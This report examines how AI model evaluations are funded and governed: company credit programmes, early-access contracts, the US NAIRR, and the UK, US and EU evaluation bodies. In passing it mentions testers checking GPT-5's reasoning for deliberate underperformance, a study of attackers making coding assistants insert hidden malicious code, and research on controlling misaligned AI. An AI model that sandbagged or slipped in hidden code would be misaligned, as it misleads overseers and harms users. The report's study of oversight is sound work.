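Successful applicants would run a pilot for a few weeks, and Anthropic would then either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished test. Applicants could also distribute their tests to governments and other developers. The priority list still worked as an earmark, since Anthropic chose the subjects and decided which pilots to continue. The company might also become the main customer for tests of its own models.

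| Programme | Typical or maximum support | Time to use it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research: Accelerating Foundation Models Research | $20,000 in credits (2023 call) | About four months | Closed, with a successor on AI agents |
| AWS: Cloud Credit for Research | $5,000 for students, no cap for staff | One year | Open |
| University of Central Florida: Amazon Research Awards | $70,000–$80,000 in cash, plus credits | Credits expire | Held a spring round |
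| Google: Cloud research credits | $5,000, or $1,000 for PhD students | One year | Open |
| Google: Gemini Academic Program | API credits and higher limits | At Google's discretion | Open in June |
| NVIDIA: Academic Grant Program | 30,000 H100 hours | Six months | Open, with quarterly rounds |
| OpenAI: Researcher Access Program | $1,000 in API credits | One year | Open |
| Anthropic: External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 in API credits | Not stated | Open |
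| The Stack: Anthropic's call for evaluations | Pilot funding, then expansion or purchase | Pilot of a few weeks | Unclear |

Companies also give credits through public programmes, including the US national AI research resource and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

### Free tokens and early access

API credits are usually worth closer to their face value than cloud credits. Many companies rent out similar chips, but a closed model is available only from its developer and a few cloud partners. An evaluator is therefore unlikely to find the same tokens at 40% below list price. An unreleased model has no market price. Developers give some evaluators, including METR, free tokens without a fixed credit limit.

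Access to a model before its release is much harder to get than credits. Anthropic excludes unreleased models from its researcher programme and reserves them for "a very limited number" of testing partners. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* names METR and the British and American government institutes among the company's outside testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025).

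In December 2024, OpenAI also invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. Its *Early access for safety testing* suggested that they build new evaluations or demonstrate dangerous capabilities. Applications closed three weeks later, on 10 January 2025. Under the *Early Access Terms* (2024), OpenAI could read researchers' prompts to enforce its rules and could end their access without notice.

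**Usage rules.** Free credits do not usually exempt researchers from a developer's ordinary rules. Anthropic can take action against researchers whose prompts trigger too many violations, even if they are testing for jailbreaks. It may exempt people who work closely with its staff, and it sends other jailbreak researchers to a separate programme that pays for reports of flaws. OpenAI also holds researchers to its usage policies and tells those who lose access to appeal.

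Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of the seven leading developers it examined fully protected outside researchers acting in good faith. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. Usage rules serve a purpose, because a tester asking for help with a weapon looks much like a criminal asking for it, but they put the greatest risk on people who test for serious misuse. A $1,000 credit does little to make up for losing an account mid-project.

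**Rate limits.** A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an evaluator can send in a given time. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent five times on each of 100 tasks, and each run uses a million tokens. At a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, the 500 runs would take about three and a half days. If four evaluators doing the same work shared the limit equally, each would need about two weeks. Extra credits would not help, because the evaluators could not use them any faster.

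Testers interviewed in July 2026 for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* said they often share a single access point with other evaluators and quickly reach its limits. Some also said they now get much less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. With five days and a quarter of the limit above, an evaluator could finish only about 180 of the 500 rollouts and would have to drop some tasks or repeats. Axios doesn't say how many testers have had their time cut, or by which companies, so its report is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

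**Testing windows and voluntary access.** Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from developers giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Voluntary access explains the limits on time and access, which developers control, better than it explains the cost of benchmarks. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A law guaranteeing access would not lower that price, and evaluators could not use cloud credits or free tokens to buy the flaws.

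The EU code covers time and access for independent evaluators, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026, just after the Axios report. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training, because he thinks a badly aligned model could cause harm inside the company before it is released. This would require developers to share models more often, and while they are still changing them.

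**Publication review.** Developers also set conditions on what testers can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts. Testers can use their work in non-commercial publications if OpenAI first approves it in writing. The contract terms and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. Another excerpt makes an exception for academic results obtained with the publicly released version of a model, and ends most confidentiality after two years, though trade secrets stay protected.

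OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit the grounds on which it can refuse approval. It has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, so the review does not prevent all independent publication, but these examples do not show whether it has rejected or softened others. OpenAI offers all its testers payment, API credits or both, and says no payment depends on the results. This removes one direct way to reward a favourable finding, though testers still depend on the company for access to its next model.

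### What company support makes possible

The case for this support is strongest where only the model's developer can provide it. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards so they could measure what the model could do without its refusals. Other testers could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

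Credits also help researchers with little money, whom OpenAI prioritizes. Some company-supported projects would probably not have happened otherwise, but it is hard to know how many. Microsoft's count of 200 projects does not separate those that depended on its credits from those that would have been funded elsewhere. A comparison with rejected applicants would be better evidence.

Developers have reasons to limit access as well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the forum's members, which are leading AI companies. It recommends giving testers only the information they need, and only after they have shown they can protect it. A model without safeguards could do real damage if it leaked, so some security conditions are reasonable. The forum also acknowledges that outside testing needs more computing and sustainable funding.

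Some tests are so large that companies do not ask outsiders to run them. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained them to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. It asked outside experts to review its methods and results rather than repeat the tests, because few organisations have the equipment and skills to do so. OpenAI changed the final tests in response to the reviewers' advice. But as the Frontier Model Forum notes, a review of methods can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. A large grant of computing might have let another team repeat the tests, provided it also had the engineers.

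### Cloud providers' stakes in AI developers

Several companies that give cloud credits also have a financial interest in the models being tested. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build their own models. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. The Stack put Amazon's backing at $4 billion in 2024. An evaluator that refuses money from Anthropic but tests Claude with AWS credits still depends on a company that gains when Claude does well.

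Cloud credits create less dependence on a provider than a contract for early access does. A cloud provider does not control access to every model, and the standard AWS and Google credit terms do not require recipients to submit their findings for approval. Evaluators can also reduce their dependence by splitting the work between providers, though each extra cloud adds engineering work.

The terms on conflicts of interest mostly protect the donor. AWS requires recipients to confirm that the credits will not create a conflict of interest for AWS. Google requires them to confirm that accepting credits will not harm Google's ability to do business with their institution, probably because many public bodies restrict gifts from suppliers. A reader cannot learn from either confirmation whether the evaluator has a reason to favour the donor's products.

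The influence may be greater at renewal, since one-year credits often don't last long enough for a continuing series of tests. AWS asks researchers who apply for more credits to share their outcomes so far. An evaluator that had found a serious fault in an Amazon or Anthropic model would then be reporting it to a company with a stake in the results while asking that company for another year of computing.

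## What has the US national AI research resource supported?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers free use of computers, AI models and datasets. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, leads it with 13 other agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations. Many of the donors also run the credit programmes described above, but researchers apply to NAIRR, a public programme, instead of to the company. NSF said in September 2026 that NAIRR had supported over 800 research projects.

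### From task force to operations centre

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF and the White House science office to form a task force on whether the country needed a national AI research resource (NAIRR) and how to build it. According to NSF, the task force had 12 expert members, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations. It started in June 2021, proposed building NAIRR in phases, and dissolved in April 2023. NSF launched a NAIRR pilot in January 2024. Government Technology reports that the original impetus for the pilot came from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

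In its first year, the pilot supported more than 250 research projects, and researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software and is one of NAIRR's donors. At Hugging Face's price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, those requests would have cost about $250 million, though many were probably for older, cheaper chips. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that helps explain why demand was high. A typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

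The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported a long-term version, and NSF invited bids for an operations centre that September. A year later it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre's duties include building a single web portal, supporting and training users, and coordinating the organisations that provide computing, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

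The award does not pay for that computing. The terms in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) rule out spending the money on research projects, on buying or operating the computers that researchers use, or on competitions to select new resources. The award averages $7 million a year, while NSF (2026) puts its research computing office's 2025 spending at $249 million. NAIRR's computers come from that office's other programmes, from agencies such as the Department of Energy, and from donors. The new centre does not add computing time, but it may make existing time easier for evaluators to find and use.

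More computing may come from a separate $100 million programme for regional AI hubs, which NSF announced in August 2026. It will start with 10 hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). NSF wants the hubs to widen access to computing and train people to use it.

NAIRR's long-term position is still uncertain. In June 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) noted that Congress had not fully authorised the resource or given it its own funding. The CREATE AI Act, which would fully authorise it, was reintroduced in the House of Representatives with bipartisan support in March 2025, but OpenMined's *Two Years In* still described the act as a proposal in March 2026. NSF can also stop funding the operations centre if its priorities change, the centre performs badly or money runs short. An evaluator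 planning to test new models every year for five years therefore cannot yet rely on NAIRR for computing.

### How projects get computing time

Applicants write up to three pages about their project, the computing it needs and their team's experience. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, set out the steps that follow:

1. At least two reviewers assess each request, in rounds held about once a month.
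2. A committee matches the successful projects to computers, credits or models. Every organisation that provides resources has a representative on it.
3. Applicants hear the result within three months.
4. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Researchers have 12 months to use what they receive.

Researchers can get a smaller start-up allocation faster. Reviewers decide on start-up requests within two weeks, but each allocation covers only one resource for up to three months.

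The ordinary process is too slow for testing a model in the last weeks before its release. It works better for developing a benchmark, or for a team that already has an allocation when a new model appears. There is no fixed limit on how much computing a team can request. Running one agent on all 75 MLE-bench competitions at once would occupy 75 GPUs for a day.

Whether an evaluator gets that much depends on competition from other applicants. The government systems open to NAIRR users in January 2026 included about 1,360 H100-generation chips. Running continuously for a year, these would supply about 12 million GPU-hours, an eighth of what researchers requested in the pilot's first year. Older chips and donated cloud computing add to that supply, but NAIRR users share the government systems with other scientists.

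NAIRR provides no money for research, and NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants to have other funding in place. Like cloud credits, an allocation cannot pay for engineers, human graders or expert baselines. Reviewers also consider whether the team has relevant experience, which probably favours established laboratories. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023. Those figures predate NAIRR, but it uses many of the same systems.

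Researchers who use NAIRR must make their results openly available. This is a clear advantage for evaluators over early-access contracts that let the developer review publications. But the requirement makes NAIRR a poor fit for some dangerous-capability tests, because a full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous.

Government computers can run open models but not closed ones such as Claude and GPT. Evaluators who want free access to closed models through NAIRR need a donor, and the donor's representative sits on the matching committee. Applicants can ask to be hidden from companies and other non-government partners, but only if they request government resources alone, so a team that wants OpenAI's credits to look for faults in OpenAI's models cannot hide its plan from OpenAI.

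This arrangement has a practical basis, since donors know best what their systems can handle and how much capacity they have left. Donors do turn projects down. OpenMined writes that some proposals it reviewed were not "a fit", and that in the first year NAIRR rejected proposals "without clear recourse", a problem it says has since eased. Neither statement concerns an evaluation of a donor's own model, so neither is evidence that a company has blocked an unwelcome test.

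### How testing lost its priority

The pilot's first call for projects closed on 1 March 2024, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*. The call gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed five kinds of research. The first was "Testing, evaluating, verifying, and validating AI systems". The others were improving accuracy while controlling bias, making models more interpretable and private, protecting them from attacks, and assuring that they act in line with society's values. The pilot would consider projects on health, the environment and education only "secondarily". The reviewers' first criterion was how well a project fitted the theme, so proposals to evaluate AI systems had an advantage.

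A later, undated version of the call appears in the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research*. One of its five subject areas is AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. The others are cancer and health, farming and infrastructure, manufacturing, and the environment.

By January 2026 the call had six focus areas, none of which included safety or testing by name. The closest was "Advancing AI methods that enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust". The others covered automation, sensitive data, simulations, open-source tools and workforce training.

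NAIRR's official goals also changed. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop from December 2024, lists "advancing safe, secure, and trustworthy AI in research and society" among the pilot's goals. NSF's terms for the operations centre, published on 2 September 2025, replace this with "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust" and omit an earlier goal of increasing the diversity of talent.

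The goals therefore probably changed between December 2024 and September 2025. The Trump administration, which took office in that period, is a likely cause, but it may not explain the whole shift because the undated call could be from before January 2025.

Evaluations are still eligible, and Dahan and colleagues give "Benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of what researchers can do with NAIRR. But evaluators now compete, at best, on equal terms with researchers training models to find new materials. Tests of social impact may be the hardest to get supported, since a study of how a model treats different ethnic groups has to count as research on "trust" or fall outside the focus areas.

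### What companies contributed, and for what

NSF lists what each donor promised during the pilot, and Dahan and colleagues show which of those resources were open to applicants in January 2026.

| Donor | Contribution | Earmark | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts | Open |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access and ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions | Open |
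| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Climate change projects | Open |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure credits, plus access to leading models | No single topic | Open |
| NVIDIA | $30 million, including $24 million of cloud computing | No single topic | Cloud on pause |
| Amazon | Credits for at least 20 research projects | No single topic | On pause |

OpenAI's $1 million is the only set of credits on the list reserved for safety and evaluation. It is a thousand times the largest award in the company's own researcher programme, but about 2% of the $51 million that OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA promised together. Most of that $51 million is in services, which donors tend to value at list price. Evaluators can also apply for the rest, in competition with all other applicants.

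Anthropic earmarked its support for climate researchers using Claude as a tool, so it does not cover testing Claude itself. An evaluator comparing the safety of GPT and Claude could get free tokens for GPT under these pledges but would need another source for Claude, such as Anthropic's own researcher programme.

Microsoft contributes a broader range of resources, including tools for research on fairness, reliability and privacy. It also provides access to OpenAI's models through Azure, which gives evaluators a second route to those models. Microsoft offers its larger clusters of A100 chips to "select" projects that develop AI for science.

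Google's cloud was paused, as were NVIDIA's and Amazon's, so three of the largest cloud services were unavailable to new projects two years into the pilot. The pauses do not prove that a donor withdrew, because researchers may have used up what the companies promised.

Some contributions are small but useful for evaluation. IBM offered datasets and benchmarks for testing safety and trust. MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs industry benchmarks, offered a platform for testing AI systems, and Hugging Face offered 100 computing grants that can cover model evaluation. Voltage Park, a company that rents out AI chips, promised one million GPU-hours without specifying a topic, which would be worth $2.5 million at H100 prices. Evaluators who used those hours would not depend on the developer of the model they were testing for computing. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US Center for AI Standards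 and Innovation, contributes advice on testing.

### How many projects evaluate AI systems?

The pilot posts every project's title and abstract on its website, so it is possible in principle to count the evaluations. NSF's announcements give only totals for all kinds of research combined, which is not enough to estimate the share that are evaluations.

A reasonable rule for counting evaluation projects would be to include only those whose main purpose is to measure what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. This would exclude projects that build a medical model and report its accuracy, as well as studies of how models work internally.

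NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects, two of which meet this rule. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. They found that attackers could target the assistants themselves as well as the software they write. A Cornell University team built KnotGym, a simulated environment that tests how well AI models can tie and untie knots. The models did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex.

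The other three projects were a model that identifies farm pests, a model that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and a system for studying the inner workings of language models. NSF chose all five to show the range of NAIRR's work, so two out of five is very weak evidence about the other 800. Only the security study is directly relevant to a governance decision, such as whether a company should let its programmers use a coding assistant.

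The first round of awards suggests that the programme always supported other work too, even when evaluations had priority. In May 2024, NSF and the Department of Energy chose 35 projects. Axios (2024) reported that they included work on deepfake detection, AI safety and medical diagnosis. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* also mentions a model for aquatic sciences. Stanford University's awards went to robotics and to computer vision in hospitals, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024). A change in the wording of the call may therefore have affected the mix of projects less than it seems. A count of each type of project by year would show whether this is the case.

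Totals also count awards, whether or not researchers used them. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) studied the public documents of ten programmes that give academics access to AI, including the NAIRR pilot, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. It also describes one case, outside NAIRR, in which a researcher received 25 places on a company's AI service, asked the university for permission to use them, and had no substantive reply after 18 days. NAIRR requires progress reports, so it should have better information than its published totals contain.

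NSF planned its own study of the pilot for the 2026 fiscal year. NSF said the study would examine either the lessons or the early results from a single priority topic. The study would reveal little about evaluations unless NSF chose AI safety as the topic.

### NSF's own grants for safety and evaluation

NSF invests more than $700 million a year in AI research, according to its *Super Intelligence*. Unlike NAIRR allocations, its ordinary grants can pay salaries. For example, NSF made two awards of $300,000 each for *Evaluation Concepts for Assessing and Improving Large Language Models*, a project on whether models' answers are factual, informative and safe. One of them went to Cornell University and runs from July 2025 to June 2028. The two awards together provide $200,000 a year, enough for two doctoral students if each costs $100,000 a year in pay, tuition and overheads. The team could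 then apply to NAIRR for computing, since it would have the separate funding that NAIRR expects.

NSF has also co-funded some programmes with outside donors. Amazon co-funded NSF's research programme on fairness in AI from 2019, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) co-funded Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, from 2023. NSF chose the winners of the fairness grants without Amazon, so the company had less influence over individual projects than donors have through NAIRR's matching committee.

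New NSF grants have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but the number of new grants fell by about 20% and the success rate dropped from 26% to 19%. More of the money is going to fewer, larger projects, which puts smaller proposals, such as a $300,000 request to design a better test, at a disadvantage. NSF is also merging its funding calls into fewer, broader programmes. The Cornell award came from a general programme on machine intelligence, so evaluation proposals already have to compete with other AI research.

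In April 2025, NSF also began terminating existing grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive reports that some of them concerned deepfake detection, which had been a selling point of NAIRR's first awards less than a year earlier. Public funding frees evaluators from having to please an AI company, but it can end when the government's priorities change.

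## What do government evaluation bodies pay for?

A government evaluation body can pay for a whole test, whereas NAIRR offers computing time but not researchers' salaries. The body employs the testers, buys the computing and negotiates with developers for access to their models. Some of these bodies also pay outsiders, through contracts for specified work or grants for research. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each have such a body, with very different budgets and powers.

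### The UK AI Security Institute

DSIT, the science department that housed the institute until July 2026, planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, equal to half the £240 million planned for those four years. If the institute spread the new money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year. A Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), calls the institute the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates leading AI models.

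At October's exchange rate, £60 million is about $80 million, or 2,000 times what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent on its 21,730 rollouts. Running standard agent benchmarks would therefore take only a small part of the institute's budget. Staff, secured test environments and trials with human participants are likely to cost much more.

The institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. At an assumed £150,000 each for pay and overheads, 100 people would cost £15 million a year, a quarter of the planned budget. In July 2025 a minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament that besides testing models, the institute researches the possible effects of AI risks and develops ways to reduce them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The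 budget is therefore an upper limit on what the institute spends on evaluations.

The institute also has "priority access to top models". In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers provide this access voluntarily, so a larger budget would not guarantee it.

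The AI Security Institute gives some of its money to outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund, announced in early 2025, offered up to £200,000 per project to researchers anywhere in the world. The institute earmarked the fund for four security challenges, in fields such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI.

### The American and European bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in fiscal year 2024. That was about an eighth of what Britain now plans to spend each year. But the American centre can call on specialists elsewhere in government, including those at the Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories. Like the British institute, it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

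The EU AI Office is a regulator. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied with the law, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk. The office can appoint independent experts to do the work and can request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

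This means a developer cannot end the AI Office's access because it disliked the last report, as it can with the British and American bodies. But the office still needs people who can use the access well. Article 92 covers models already on the market, so it does not give the office access in the weeks before a release, when the British institute does some of its most useful work.

The AI Office buys some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for six contracts, worth up to €9.08 million in total, for technical help with AI safety. Four of the contracts each cover one of the four risks that the EU code requires developers to examine. The fifth covers wider risks to society, and the sixth is for software to run AI agents through many different tests. The contractors on the five risk topics help the office work out how harm could occur, build evaluations and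 watch for new dangers.

The average contract is worth about €1.5 million. At an assumed €150,000 per person per year, that would pay for five specialists for two years, with nothing left for computing or human trials. Private gifts, such as the one from Founders Pledge for manipulation evaluations, supplement these contracts.

Contracts and grants give a government different kinds of control. A regulator that contracts for an evaluation can specify the question, the method and the deadline, and it needs that control if it plans to act on the result. With a grant, researchers propose the questions and may look for problems that officials haven't thought of. The funder still decides which proposals to support, which is more complicated when several funders decide together.

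### The Alignment Project

The UK institute's flagship grant programme supports research on alignment and on controlling AI systems that do not behave as intended. The government launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). The money comes from governments, charities, investors and AI companies. The first backers included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, two British research funders, a Canadian research institute and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

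The project offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in AWS credits, and venture capital for companies. The government did not say whether the credits were part of the £15 million. If the credits were worth 42% of face value, as in the earlier cloud-credit example, the £5 million would be worth £2.1 million to recipients.

By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three other funders had joined, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). OpenAI provided £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and a fifth of the total. The government did not publish amounts for Microsoft or Anthropic, so the share from AI developers and cloud companies could be considerably larger than a fifth.

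The programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About one application in 13 succeeded, compared with roughly one in five at the US National Science Foundation in 2025. The average award was about £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have supported 33 projects, so the later money probably paid for almost half of the 60.

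Applicants to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project first submitted a short description of the problem, their plan and their budget. Reviewers at the institute, called research sponsors, judged whether each idea was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could carry it out. Each shortlisted team then spent about three weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor before a panel assessed the full applications. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the institute kept sponsors off this panel so that they could not argue for teams they had helped. A selection board made the funding decisions.

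The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allowed each funder to review and score applications "according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. An AI company could therefore have declined to pay for a project that might embarrass it. Another funder could still have supported the project, which is an advantage of having more than a dozen backers. The institute's account of the awards does not suggest that a company blocked a proposal, but it also does not explain how the donors' scores affected the outcome.

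OpenAI and Microsoft probably did not influence what researchers proposed, because applications closed on 10 September 2025, five months before the government announced that the two companies had joined. Anthropic and Amazon were publicly listed as backers from the start, so applicants could have had those companies' interests in mind.

Some backers paid for particular projects. Two of the grants went to researchers at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta. Amii (2026) reported that the money came from a Canadian public research programme run by CIFAR, one of the project's backers, so it did not come from an AI company. If the source of every grant were reported, outsiders could check whether company money went to different topics from public money.

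The project's advisers can also have ties to applicants. The AI Security Institute says that its expert advisers guide the project's "direction and research focus". One of them is Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and one of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. This is a potential conflict of interest, though not evidence that Bengio helped choose the grant. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and the institute said it would consider conflicts from the first review onwards. If it published who stepped aside from which decisions, readers could check whether Bengio stepped aside from this one.

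The institute's grants cover all eligible costs, including salaries, software, computing and some overheads. They suit evaluators better than cloud credits or a NAIRR allocation, which cannot be used to pay staff. However, the institute usually pays monthly in arrears, and only after it receives reports on agreed milestones. A university can wait for the money, but a small nonprofit may need savings or a loan to cover its first months of salaries.

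Recipients own what they produce, and the project receives a free licence to use it. Limits on publication depend on the funder and are decided case by case, so applicants could not know when they applied whether a funder would want to approve their results. Researchers using NAIRR, by contrast, know from the start that they must make theirs public. Venture capital investors receive a share of the company they fund, so an investor in a testing company gains when that company wins customers, which may include the developers whose models it tests.

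**How much of it is evaluation.** The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes the aim as developing "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". The institute highlighted three of the 60 projects:

- LawZero is designing an AI system that keeps track of how trustworthy its information is and has one component check another's hypotheses.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and limits on an AI system's memory could shape its behaviour.
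- Physicists at Stanford are working on a training method whose results are easier to predict.

None of the three is mainly an evaluation. The institute chose them to show the programme's range, so they are weak evidence about the other 57, but they fit the stated aim. Some of the money will still pay for tests, because a researcher who invents a safeguard has to measure whether it works. Counting the whole £27 million as support for evaluations would greatly overstate that support.

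In February 2026 the government said that a second round of grants would open that summer, but it did not open as planned. The institute now says on its website that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is "unlikely", although it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. A research group that had hired staff in the hope of a second grant would have had to find other funding at short notice, even though the institute's own budget was about to grow.

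### How governments choose the topics

Governments' priorities affect what their evaluators study, even though governments have no product to sell. The British institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said at the time that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on the criminal misuse of AI. In a statement reproduced in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, linked the change to national security, economic growth and protecting citizens from crime.

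The change narrowed the subjects the institute could be expected to produce evidence on. A study of whether a model gives worse medical advice to some ethnic groups would have fitted a broad idea of safety, but it would be hard to justify as security. The institute already spent much of its effort on dangerous capabilities, so the new name partly described its existing work. The explicit exclusion of bias matters more than the name, because researchers and staff can infer from it which proposals are unlikely to succeed.

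The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also asked the centre to assess foreign AI systems and to oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies. This last instruction has little to do with testing, and it gives the centre an interest in the commercial success of some of the developers it evaluates.

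The centre's work soon reflected these priorities. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In September the centre published an evaluation that compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on performance, cost and security, and measured how often the DeepSeek models repeated official Chinese narratives. These are reasonable questions for a government deciding whether its agencies should use the models. But a programme that checks Chinese models for political bias more closely than American ones will produce a lopsided record, even if each test is sound. A company's earmark can cause the same kind of selection effect.

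The bodies' international network has also changed its name, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its ten members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. A name about measurement may help the network survive changes of government, because members can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on which risks matter most.

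Industrial policy also competes with evaluation for money and attention. HM Treasury's October package put £165 million into biosecurity, £120 million into the AI Security Institute, £70 million into a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems, and £60 million into cyber defence. Another £60 million went to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies. The minister in the Lords debate had already put the government's spending on such "sovereign" AI at £1.6 billion, including £1.1 billion for hardware. If the institute ever tests a company in which the fund has invested, the British state will be evaluating a company it partly owns. This conflict is mainly a concern for the future, because most of the leading models come from American companies.

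In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office works directly for the prime minister, which may help test results reach decision-makers. It also leads the effort to get civil servants to use AI, so a serious fault in a widely used model would embarrass the department that employs the testers. The October increase in funding suggests that the move has not weakened political support for the institute.

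The government now works closely with the companies it tests, as its biosecurity funding shows. Of the £165 million for biosecurity, £100 million will pay for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Most or all of the companies' contribution is in kind, so it probably costs them much less than £200 million.

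The lab will be an independent nonprofit that uses AI to detect disease outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments, not an evaluation body. Even so, the government now has more to lose from a quarrel with either company. Months after OpenAI promised £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute published unfavourable findings on the company's GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that such ties have not stopped the institute from publishing criticism so far. But one critical report cannot rule out milder influence, such as on what the institute chooses to test next.

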